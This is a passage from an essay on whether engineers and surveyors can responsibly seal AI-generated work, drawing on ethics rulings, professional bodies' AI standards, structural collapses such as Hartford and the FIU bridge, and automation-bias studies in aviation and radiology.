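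The opinion also softened an earlier ruling, Case 86-2. The chief engineer of a large firm had sealed his staff's plans without a detailed review, because there were too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. The review board found this unethical, and read "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to do every task himself. Many engineers objected that firms did not work that way. In 1990 the board agreed that an engineer could seal plans he had not prepared if he had checked them in some detail, because the code had to reflect prevailing practice and could not set an impossible standard.

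That reasoning poses a problem for AI-assisted work because, if most engineers begin to seal AI-generated designs after a light review, that will become the prevailing practice and its defenders will have a precedent. They would still have to show that it was reasonable, since the review board also described the code as a benchmark of "reasonable and rational methods". In the same opinion, the board warned that a system's past success may tempt engineers to adopt a solution they neither prepared nor fully understand. Psychologists now study this temptation as part of automation bias, the tendency to give a program's output too much weight.

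In NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), a chemical engineer with no experience designing buildings or roads relied on software for the knowledge he lacked. He ordered a CD-ROM that was advertised as letting him design and cost any construction project by pointing and clicking, even if he had never designed a highway, and he began to offer design services. The review board held that this was unethical and compared it to buying a certificate from a diploma mill. It said competence had to come from education and experience, and that by relying on the disc he was certifying himself.

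A current AI model can do far more than a disc of standard designs, and can explain its choices to a beginner. The ruling would still apply to a chemical engineer who used one to design a highway, because he would have difficulty noticing a wrong answer. By contrast, the review board accepted that Engineer A was competent to design the groundwater works and could have found the errors by checking properly.

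### When a program produces the whole design

Suppose an engineer gives a program the architect's model and the site data for an office block, and an hour later it returns a complete structural design with calculations. She spends three weeks checking the design, recalculates every important member and finds nothing wrong. On a strict reading of NSPE's definition, she still cannot seal the drawings, because she reviewed them after the program had prepared them and had no part in the design.

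Case 20-2, NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, supports the strict reading. A public agency's staff decided how to repair each stretch of its underground utility lines, then hired a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to design the repairs and had reviewed the drawings. The review board nevertheless held that sealing them would be unethical, because the agency's staff had made the engineering decisions. Clients who expect such a seal are asking for "plan-stamping". The agency's own engineers were the right people to seal the drawings. A program has no licence, so if the engineer who checked the office block cannot seal the design, nobody can.

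The two situations differ in an important way, which is whether the engineer can verify the work. The agency had not given the firm its data on the condition of the pipes, so the firm's engineer could not have verified the repairs. The engineer with the office block has all the data. Moreover, in Case 24-2 the review board accepted a report that Engineer A had checked mainly after the AI drafted it, citing the thorough review. The board may regard writing as different from design, which would be sensible because Engineer A could look up facts about a chemical in a journal, but no journal could confirm that a drainage layout suited the site.

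The review board suggests treating the program much like an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints at the start. She then questions the program's recommendations, makes sure she understands the results, and accepts them only when they meet her standards and the profession's. On this view, she takes part from the beginning because she has framed the problem, and the program makes its choices under her direction.

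This helps, but a program differs from an intern. An intern takes several days to design a floor, and the questions he asks show the engineer what he has misunderstood. If he is unsure about the load factors, he will probably ask, whereas the tool in the beam example left them out without any sign of doubt. The engineer also gets to know an intern's weaknesses over months of work, but a supplier can replace a model overnight. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, advises in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". If an engineer can only monitor a program, it is hard to see how she meets a definition that requires personal supervision.

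A better solution is to divide the job into stages. The program could propose the structural scheme, the loads, the analysis model and the member sizes one at a time, and wait for the engineer to approve or change each before continuing. She would then control the decisions as the work developed, which should satisfy even a strict reading of the definition. In the beam example, she would have seen a load of 90 kN/m before the program chose any steel. But staged approval takes time, and it doesn't help if the engineer approves everything without thinking.

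The strict definition can favor an engineer who attends every design meeting and then glances at the drawings over one who spends three weeks recalculating the design, though the recalculation surely protects the public better. Independent checkers are valuable partly because they had no hand in the design, but they normally check the work of a designer who understands the building. When a program produces the design, the engineer may be the only person who understands the building. If she sees only the finished calculation for a balcony, she can confirm that the brackets will carry a timber deck without learning that the architect has changed the deck to stone. This is probably the best reason to require her involvement from the start.

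### How the professional bodies' rules differ

The strictest rules on AI come from RICS, the surveyors' institution, whose members measure land, value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out a standard that has bound RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. RICS considers its standards in disciplinary proceedings and expects courts to consider them too.

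NCEES, the American council of licensing boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI at its 2025 annual meeting (NCEES, 2025). The statement does not bind engineers unless their state adopts it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors enclosed the full text with its January letter and told licensees that the statement was not part of Idaho law or rule.

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) interprets binding state rules. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors wrote the guidelines and also enforces those rules, so the guidelines fall between binding rules and advice.

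In Europe, the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* advises firms. So does *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, which Cortis, Edman and colleagues wrote for Engineers Europe, a body that represents engineers across the continent.

| Source | Is it binding? | Must the client know about the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Pullinger and Rowlands, for RICS | Yes, for members and regulated firms | Yes, in writing and in advance |
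| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Guidelines that interpret binding rules | No requirement |
| NCEES, Position Statement 6.10 | No, unless a state adopts it | No requirement |
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | No | Only if the contract requires it, but engineers should consider it |
| Institution of Structural Engineers | No | Yes, as advice |
| Cortis and colleagues, for Engineers Europe | No | No requirement |

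The RICS standard applies when an AI output has a material impact on a surveying service, for example when a surveyor relies on an AI summary of documents to write a report. An appropriately qualified surveyor must then prepare or supervise a written decision on whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose, and must accept responsibility by name for using the output. The decision must list the assumptions, the main concerns, the reasons for those concerns and anything that could reduce them. If the output is not fit for its purpose, the client must be told in writing.

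This differs from responsible charge because the surveyor need not have taken part in producing the output, but the written decision is better evidence of checking than a seal. If the engineer in the beam example had needed to list her assumptions, she might have written that the tool applied the load factors, and then checked whether it had. The risk is that firms will copy the same list from one job to the next.

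The standard also requires firms to assess whether AI is the most appropriate tool for a task, keep a register of the AI systems they use and review their AI risks every quarter. Before they buy a system, they must ask the supplier in writing about its training data and the extent of the supplier's liability. If the supplier does not answer fully, the firm must record the resulting risks. Firms also need express written consent from those affected before they upload confidential data, so the standard forbids the mistake Engineer A made with private information.

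North Carolina's guidelines are closer to NSPE's definition. The licensee must be directly involved throughout the development of the work and must keep records of the AI program's inputs and outputs. She must also "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". For the steel beam, this takes two lines of arithmetic. For a whole building, she would need a conventional analysis package and a lot of time. Since a language model's wording varies, the sensible reading is that she must be able to reach the same engineering result. The test excludes people like the chemical engineer with the CD-ROM. It does less to prevent carelessness, because the engineer in the beam example was capable of working out the right load and still signed the wrong one.

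The NCEES statement is less specific, but it is stronger on this point because it requires licensed professionals to independently check AI outputs before using them, not just to be able to. Results should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data and assumptions behind them. NCEES also asks the state boards to write specific rules or guidelines.

Cortis and colleagues recommend more checking as the risk rises. If AI is used only to tidy up a document's wording, a basic review is enough. For preliminary analysis, a competent engineer should compare the output with known data, calculations or standards. Anything that influences a design decision, a safety-critical element or a formal sign-off needs formal verification, a clear trail back to the source data, and an independent review. They add that engineers are personally responsible for the work they sign off, and should approve only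 what they understand and can justify. The beam would fall into the highest category, and an independent reviewer would have had a good chance of finding the missing factors.

The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends that a senior engineer review any design an AI produces, and that the most junior engineers not use such tools until they have shown that they understand the process themselves. Many countries require "competent persons" to carry out design, and the Institution asks, but does not answer, whether firms meet this requirement when they use AI to do it. In England, which has such a requirement, the safest approach is for a competent engineer to direct the work and make the decisions, which is similar to responsible charge.

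American architects have a more flexible test. NCARB, the national council of architects' licensing boards, defines "responsible control" as having ultimate authority over the design and technical decisions, and the knowledge and ability to "oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. The definition does not rule out reviewing a design after it is finished, so an architect could more easily accept a complete design from a program. NCARB has surveyed practitioners on whether the definition is adequate for AI. Martins (2024), in *Architecture board weighs in on AI use in the profession*, reports that 150 members of licensing boards discussed AI at a workshop in June 2024. They were divided but agreed on some points, and NCARB then adopted a position on AI.

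The most recent addition is a position statement from CIBSE, the British institution for building services engineers, who design heating, ventilation and lighting. Traviss (2026) reported it in November 2026 in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*. CIBSE summarises the statement as support for innovation together with professional accountability, human judgement and building safety.

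All these bodies address the people who use AI, but NSPE also addresses the people who make it. It says that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. If legislators adopted this, the supplier of the beam tool would have duties to the public, along with the engineer who signed its output.

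The professional bodies disagree most about disclosure. RICS requires it in order to maintain clients' trust, and the terms of engagement must explain which parts of the service involve AI, how to seek redress and whether the client can opt out. The review board argued against a general duty on the grounds that engineers do not disclose their other software either. That argument is reasonable for a tool that finds clauses in a building code, but less so for one that chooses the structure. Even when AI use is disclosed, a paragraph in the terms of engagement may inform a client no better than the consent forms that O'Neill criticised, and the people who later live in the building will not read it.

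### Checking a sample of the outputs

Some firms use AI to produce so many outputs that nobody could read them all. RICS accepts that a written decision about each one is generally neither necessary nor proportionate. Firms must instead examine random samples, which RICS calls dip samples, at regular intervals. The standard does not specify the sample size.

The size matters a great deal. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n outputs includes at least one error is:

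1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that 1% of the outputs are wrong and a surveyor examines 50 of them:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

If 1% of a program's outputs are wrong, a professional who checks a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of finding an error. For a 95% chance, she would need to check 299, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. A clean sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate. Even if 5.8% of the outputs were wrong, about one in twenty samples of that size would contain no errors.

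These figures assume that there are many more outputs than samples and that the surveyor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance with 50 samples drops to 22%, and she needs 598 samples to reach 95%.

Sampling catches frequent faults much better than rare ones. If a tool left the load factors out of every beam calculation, a competent engineer would discover it from the first beam she checked. A fault that occurs only with an unusual lease clause or arrangement of loads could go unnoticed for years. Members of a structure also differ in how much damage their failure would do. An engineer who sampled at random might check fifty minor floor beams and miss the one girder that holds up six columns. None of the engineering bodies' documents in the table has an allowance for sampling like the RICS standard's.

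Checking a sample also does not correct the outputs outside it. If a firm produces 10,000 valuations and 100 are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about three errors on average. Unless those three lead the firm to a common cause, the other 97 will go to clients. RICS holds the firm accountable for each of them, although no surveyor has read them. This is a problem for P4, since nobody has checked those valuations well enough to make them their own. It is still fair to hold the firm responsible, because it chose the system, decided how many outputs to check and took the fees. But those reasons apply to the organisation, and P5 is about the individual professional.

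### Discipline and the seal

There seems to be no published disciplinary decision over AI-generated plans so far. The first may be hard to recognise, because a licensing board does not need a special charge for AI. In an ordinary negligence case, *Final Order Joseph Simmons, PE* (2025), the Florida Board of Professional Engineers disciplined an engineer who had sealed materially deficient structural documents for a duplex renovation. The board fined him $1,000 plus costs of about $2,558 and barred him from structural engineering until he passed a 16-hour examination, with reviews of his structural projects to follow. A board could bring the same charge over drawings from an AI tool without mentioning the tool. Cornett advises investigators to ask not only whether the engineer used AI, but also whether it was the right tool, used in the right way and under proper oversight.

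NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions from its next annual meeting, held in August 2026. None had AI as its stated topic, so the 2025 statement is probably still NCEES's main position. One motion, printed in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), proposed a definition under which a seal represents that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". This wording is closer to the architects' term than to responsible charge. Approval would not have changed any state's law, since the motion only instructed a committee to add the definition to the template that NCEES offers legislators.

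The committee behind the motion was worried about fraud. State boards had reported more cases of forged seals, including some on work sold through online brokers. The committee acknowledged that a new definition would not stop forgers, and its chair suggested replacing images of seals with the kind of digital authentication banks use. This would make an engineer's approval much harder to forge, but it could not show whether she had checked the work before approving it.

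## Structural failures in which software or checking went wrong

Rules about signing work protect tenants only if they lead someone to check the work. Investigators have studied four structural failures closely enough to show what was wrong with each design and what people missed. The consequences for the engineers are clear in only two of these cases, the hotel walkways in Kansas City and a footbridge in Miami. Three of the four designs relied on computer analysis. Four selected failures cannot show how often accountability prevents one, because investigators don't write reports on buildings that careful engineers kept from failing.

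### The Hartford Civic Center roof

The arena in Hartford, Connecticut, had a space frame roof, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars. Brady's *Computers and engineering failure* gives its size as 91.4 m by 110 m, with 2,300 bars on four supports. Early on 18 January 1978, after a heavy snowfall, the whole roof fell into the empty arena. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, more than 5,000 people had been watching basketball there six hours earlier.

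The main mistake concerned buckling. A slender bar under compression bows sideways and fails at a load of roughly:

P = π²EI / L²

Here E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the distance between points where the bar cannot move sideways. The designer assumed that braces held the top-layer bars every 4.57 m, and the computer model used that length. If a brace at the middle of a bar does not hold it, L doubles to 9.14 m and the bar buckles at a quarter of the load. A program can apply the formula correctly and still overstate the strength fourfold if the designer gives it the wrong length.

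ASCE (2020) reports that investigators found overloads of more than 800% in some of the top bars. The bracing alone could not explain these overloads, and the design had other errors. The analysis had also applied the roof loads only to a simplified model of the frame, so it missed weaknesses in some areas.

The builders assembled the frame on the ground before lifting it, and it was already sagging more than the program had predicted. Martin and Delatte, in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, write that the sag observed during construction was twice the prediction and that the warning was ignored. They blame overconfidence in the computer's results. A sag of that size shows that the model is wrong about the roof, though not which bar is weak, and the designer only had to measure the sag and compare it with the prediction to see this. UNC Charlotte's account mentions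 a construction photograph in which two of the top bars are obviously bowed.

The city appointed a panel, whose consultants concluded that the roof had begun to fail as soon as it was complete. It is unclear whether any engineer faced a penalty.

### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. Its concrete base had 24 hollow cells, each 12 m across, and four shafts to carry the deck. On 23 August 1991 the builder, Norwegian Contractors, had almost submerged the base in a fjord near Stavanger for its final pressure tests. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS* describes a loud bang from inside at 05:49, then two smaller ones and a serious leak. The base sank, at a loss of about $700 million according to an extract from the investigation by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute.

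The wall that broke was beside a tricell, the small triangular space where three cells meet. The designers had worked out the forces in the wall by finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. If the pieces are too coarse or badly shaped, the results can be very inaccurate. SINTEF found that the analysis had underestimated the shear stresses, which tend to make one part of the wall slide past the next, by 47%, so the true stresses were about 1.9 times the calculated ones.

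An engineer can estimate this shear without a computer. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)* (2016), an exercise from an association for engineering simulation, sets out a hand calculation for a wall of this kind. The bending in the wall depends on how stiff the neighbouring parts are, so a program is useful there. The shear does not. The two ends of the wall must together hold back all the water pressing on it, and if the wall is symmetrical each end takes half:

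V = pL / 2

At a depth of 60 m, seawater presses on a wall with about 600 kN per square metre. If the wall spans 4 m between its supports, each end must resist 600 × 4 / 2 = 1,200 kN for every metre of the wall's height. A program that underestimated this by 47% would give about 640 kN. Rounding or a cautious assumption could not explain so large a difference, and a designer who saw it would have to find out which figure was wrong.

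Ivar (1997) attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors, one in the analysis and one in the layout of the steel reinforcement. The wall had no stirrups (steel loops that resist shear) where it failed. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the wall could have resisted about 20 m more water if the designers had extended the stirrups higher or made certain other bars about half a metre longer.

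The warning at Hartford was visible in the steel, whereas the clearest one at Sleipner was a mismatch between two numbers, which nobody could see without calculating the second. Ivar's lessons include better coordination between the preliminary design and the main computer analysis, more teaching of basic mechanics, and automatic warnings in commercial software.

Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the Sleipner platform, announced within two months of the loss that design errors had caused it (Oil & Gas Journal, *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, 1991). Norwegian Contractors' own inquiry agreed on the main cause, and the company then confirmed it by testing eight full-scale sections, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). It is unclear whether any individual engineer suffered for the error.

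### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into the lobby during a dance on 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened. Software had no known part in the collapse, which killed 114 people according to SGH, an engineering firm that investigated it for an insurer.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. On the approved drawings, long steel rods ran from the roof through both walkways, with a nut under each beam. Each fourth-floor nut carried only the load from the fourth-floor walkway, P. The steel fabricator's detailed drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam to the second floor. Each fourth-floor connection now had to carry the load from both walkways, 2P.

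*Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the official report by the National Bureau of Standards, found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. Doubling the load halves that to 30%. The investigators estimated from a videotape that 63 people were on the two walkways, and they put the greatest load on a fourth-floor connection at 31% of the expected strength. This close agreement is good evidence that they had found the cause. The original design also violated the code, but it would have held that evening's crowd.

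Several people had a chance to notice the problem. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed. City officials had looked at the design in 1978, but their six surviving pages of handwritten notes deal with how long the walkway steel would last in a fire. The Bureau wanted the original structural calculations, which the mayor's office tried and failed to get. A timeline in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* describes the telephone calls between the engineers and the fabricator about the change as disputed.

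There was also a possible warning in October 1979, when the architect's daily log mentioned a report that fitters were refusing to work on what appears to be the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting connections in the lobby. The entry does not record the comment, which may have had nothing to do with the rods. An earlier inspection report had noted that the walkways' bolted connections were inaccessible.

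Missouri later revoked the licences of the engineer of record and the project engineer. As its designers intended, the licensing system identified the responsible engineers and stopped them practising in the state. But despite three stamps, nobody had added the weight of the lower walkway to the load on the upper connection.

### The Florida International University bridge

In March 2018 a footbridge under construction in Miami fell onto a busy road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. Engineers had sealed both the design and an independent review of it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

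FIGG Bridge Engineers had designed the main span as a concrete truss, with a single row of sloping and upright members joining the deck to a canopy. If one member failed, no other could take over its load. At the north end, a sloping member met the deck at about 32 degrees and pushed outwards along it, and the joint had to resist that push.

FIGG underestimated the push. It had built four computer models of the bridge using two commercial packages, and one model gave a force of about 8,900 kN at this joint. The firm designed the joint from two other models, which gave less than 4,450 kN. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each built a model in different software, and all four gave forces between about 8,000 and 8,200 kN. FIGG's higher figure was therefore adequate, and the NTSB could not determine why the firm had not used it.

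FIGG also overestimated the joint's resistance. With the values it chose, the formula in the American bridge design standard comes down to:

R = 0.9 × (A × f + P)

A is the area of the steel bars crossing the joint, f is the strength of that steel, and P is the permanent force pressing the two concrete surfaces together. Much of P comes from the weight of the bridge. Designers normally multiply weight by a safety factor, here 1.25, because weight is usually a load the structure must resist. In this joint the weight added strength by pressing the surfaces together, so multiplying it by 1.25 made the joint look stronger than it was. The Federal Highway Administration strongly recommends a factor of 0.9 in such cases. FIGG's engineers erred by applying the usual safety factor, unlike the tool in the beam example, which left its factors out. Their figure for the joint's resistance was about 20%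 above the federal one. By the NTSB's rough estimate, the joint had about a quarter of the steel it needed.

Florida required an independent firm to check such an unusual design. FIGG had first planned to use another of its own offices, and had not included the cost of an outside review in its price. The firm Louis Berger then bid $110,000. Competitors quoted $85,000 and $63,000, and Louis Berger cut its fee to $61,000 and its time from ten weeks to seven, without changing the agreed scope of work. Its engineer modelled the finished bridge as a whole but did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that the budget and schedule did not allow for that analysis. Louis Berger still sealed letters certifying that the plans met the requirements. The state had refused in 2013 to approve the firm for this kind of work, but a state website mistakenly listed it as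 approved, and neither FIGG nor the state's transport department caught the error.

On 24 February, workers removing the temporary supports heard a loud crack and found that the concrete had cracked at the joint. After contractors moved the span over the road on 10 March, the cracks grew to over 16 mm wide, more than 40 times what engineers usually accept. FIGG told the building contractor, MCM, on 13 March that the cracks were not a safety issue, and proposed to retighten steel rods inside the sloping member. The company hired to do the tightening asked for the engineer of record to analyse the bridge first. MCM replied that FIGG had already confirmed there was no safety concern.

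On the morning of 15 March the engineer of record looked at the cracks. He told a meeting that they looked more significant in person than in the photographs, and that there was no safety concern. The road stayed open while a crew tightened the rods in the member. Because the member sloped, tightening them pushed the joint sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it clamped the joint together. The bridge fell just after the crew finished.

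Denney Pate, whom ENR's *The Florida International University Tragedy* (2019) names as the engineer who stamped the plans, gave up his Florida licence, and the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (2022) accepted his waiver of the right to reapply. WFSU (2024) reports that in 2021 the federal government barred the design firm, FIGG, from federally funded projects until 2029. A law firm's article, *FIGG Bridge Debarred for 10 Years* (2020), puts the settlements with injured people at more than $103 million, though other companies may have paid part of that. Florida also changed its law in July 2019 to require its transport department to review the design of any transport project on, under or over the department's land.

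### Responsibility before and after the failures

After the Miami and Kansas City collapses, individual engineers lost the right to practise where the structures had stood. These penalties matter to the injured and may have made other engineers more careful, though nobody has measured that effect. The harder question for P2 is why the prospect of such a penalty did not prevent the collapses.

Penalties probably give people a reason to check only what they doubt. The engineer of record for the bridge that collapsed in Miami went to see the cracks and still let traffic continue underneath. He presumably believed the bridge was safe, so the threat of a harsher penalty from a licensing board would hardly have changed his mind. An independent review of his repair plan might have. Someone at the morning meeting asked for one, and the NTSB lists the engineer's failure to obtain it among the causes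 of the collapse.

Naming one engineer of record (EOR) as responsible may even have made the other parties less careful, by giving them a reason to stop asking questions. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that every organisation seemed to reason that "if the EOR says it's OK, it must be OK", and that any disaster would be the EOR's fault.

But the same facts fit a nearly opposite explanation, that there was too little clear responsibility for closing the road. The inspecting firm could close it only together with the university and the state, so several parties shared the power to stop work and no single one had to use it. Landsberg's explanation seems better for the days before the collapse, since the contractor used FIGG's assurance to answer a direct request for more analysis. It does not explain Louis Berger's review, because that firm had its own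 seal and its own duty and still certified plans whose joints it had not analysed.

The failures give more support to P4, the premise that a professional can check a program's output well enough to make it her own. A competent engineer could have exposed each error with modest effort, by asking why the Hartford roof sagged, doing one line of arithmetic for Sleipner, adding two loads in Kansas City or comparing FIGG's own models. Hindsight makes it too easy to blame the people whose job was to check, though blaming them seems fair. The investigators knew which joint or wall had broken, while the Hartford designer had 2,300 bars to check. Psychologists' experiments are a better test of P4 than a few disasters.

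### AI errors in built structures

A brief search found no documented case, up to late 2026, in which an AI-generated error reached a real structure, but this is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Investigators usually examine a structure after a collapse or a complaint, and the under-designed beam from the earlier example would cause neither. Even if they did examine it, the drawings might not show that an engineer had used AI.

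Kiers (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about the strength of a steel pipe in bending. The bending moment a pipe can carry is M = σI/c, where σ is the stress the steel can take, I depends on the pipe's cross-section, and c is the distance from the centre of the pipe to its outer surface. For this pipe, c was 1.4375 inches. ChatGPT instead used the thickness of the pipe's wall, 0.203 inches, which made the pipe seem seven times as strong as it was. An engineer would probably notice an error that large, and the example does not show that anyone built anything with the result.

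Smaller errors are more likely to get built, and they can take years to discover. The Hartford roof was defective when it was finished, but it stayed in use for about five years before it collapsed. Engineers have used language models for less time than that, so similar errors in work done with them may not have been discovered yet.

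## Why people miss a program's errors

The engineer in the beam example knew that the Eurocodes require load factors. The mistake was in the first line of the output, and she signed it anyway. Psychologists first studied lapses like hers in aviation. They attribute them to automation bias, the tendency to give a program's output too much weight and look too little for evidence against it. If automation bias is strong among trained people, P4 is in doubt, because an engineer may know everything the check requires and still miss the error.

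### Commission errors, omission errors and their look-alikes

The engineer made a commission error, which means she followed wrong advice. The tool recommended an IPE 330, and she put it on the drawing.

Suppose instead that she had chosen the beam herself, forgotten the factors in a hurry, and used the tool only to review the finished drawings. The tool compares each beam with the load on it, again without factors, and lists the beams that fail. Hers is not on the list, so she doesn't look at it again. This is an omission error, because she missed a problem that the program did not point out. The software has the same fault in both versions, but this time it doesn't show her a wrong number that she could question, as it did with the commission error.

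Someone who signs off on a program's error may be showing automation bias, or may lack the skill to catch the error. For example, a graduate who had never heard of load factors would miss a mistake in them, but he would also make that mistake by hand. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know how well people do the same task without the program, and several well-known studies lack that comparison.

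Complacency is similar to automation bias, and some writers treat them as the same. It means monitoring a program too little because it has worked well so far. An engineer who stops opening the calculation files after fifty correct beam designs is complacent, even if the fifty-first is also correct. Automation bias affects the decision itself. She may open the file, see an incorrect load of 90 kN/m, and accept it because it came from the program.

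Relying on a program is sometimes justified. Nobody thinks an engineer should work out by hand the square roots her calculator displays. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. "Too much" implies a standard for how much reliance is right, and people disagree about that standard.

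### Attention, past success and the cost of checking

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias are largely the same problem of attention. When several tasks compete for people's limited attention, they take it away from the one that a program seems to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so next time they give that task a little less attention. Noticing a failure would reverse this process, but they are less likely to notice one when they are hardly watching the program.

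The time needed for checking also makes people more likely to miss errors. Suppose a full check of one beam takes ten minutes and a building has 300 beams. Checking them all takes 50 hours, which may be most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The engineer checks the first dozen, finds them all correct, and checks the next few more quickly. She has correctly learned that the tool is usually right, and each correct result makes the next check seem more like a waste of time.

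A person can miss a program's error by skipping the check, by explaining away a conflict the check reveals, or by looking at the contradictory figure without taking it in. In the last case, an engineer would sincerely say that she had reviewed the calculation.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements as they read breast X-rays. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also fixed their eyes on the images less often and for less time. These were omission errors, and the eye movements suggest that the radiologists searched less, which fits the attention account. They do not show that the AI's earlier successes were the reason.

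Linda Skitka, a psychologist who ran some of the founding experiments, has offered more social explanations. People tend to put in less effort in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as another member of the team. They also tend to defer to authority, and many think a computer is smarter than they are. These explanations are compatible with the attention account, since a person who thinks somebody else is watching has less reason to watch.

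### Students in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study comparing cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of the two. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment.

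Eighty students used a very simple flight simulator. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the right button. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of the 100 events over eight sessions, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

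| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid gave a false instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other results from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't flag, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its false instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

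The comparison group makes this experiment unusually convincing. Both groups saw the same gauges and events, and the unaided students got nearly all twelve critical events right. General carelessness or a lack of skill would have affected them too. Skitka later ran a similar test with 144 students, some of them in pairs. About half of the participants made at least one omission error, and having a second person there made no difference.

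But the students with the aid did better overall, by five events in a hundred. The aid added about 0.127 correct responses per event when it was right and took away about 0.516 per event when it was wrong. If students always behaved like this, and q is the share of events on which the aid is wrong, it would stop being worth having when:

0.127 × (1 − q) = 0.516 × q

This gives a q of about 20%. The aid in the experiment was wrong 12% of the time, so it still helped on average. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for buttons in a simulator but not for the structural members of a building.

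Like the engineer who knew about load factors, professional pilots have failed to apply a rule they knew. Aviation Today describes a test in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those in a Boeing 747-400. The researchers first reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's message. During the flight, the computer reported a fire that did not exist, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

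### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Medicine has the best evidence on whether experience protects people from missing a program's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists on breast X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked on a standard scale called BI-RADS. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

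A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, in the brain. They read 20 scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm where there was none.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms right after a correct suggestion | Mammograms right after a wrong suggestion | Brain scans called clear without AI | Same scans called clear with a false AI alarm |
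|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but in the mammography study even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The least experienced were the most likely to follow the system when it wrongly suggested a more serious category.

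These falls compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so some of the difference must be the help that readers got from the correct suggestions. The brain-scan study has the better comparison, because the same people read the same scans without AI. Its most experienced readers did not change their verdicts at all, but they contributed only 30 readings and, judging by the numbers, there were only three of them, which is too few to conclude much about experts.

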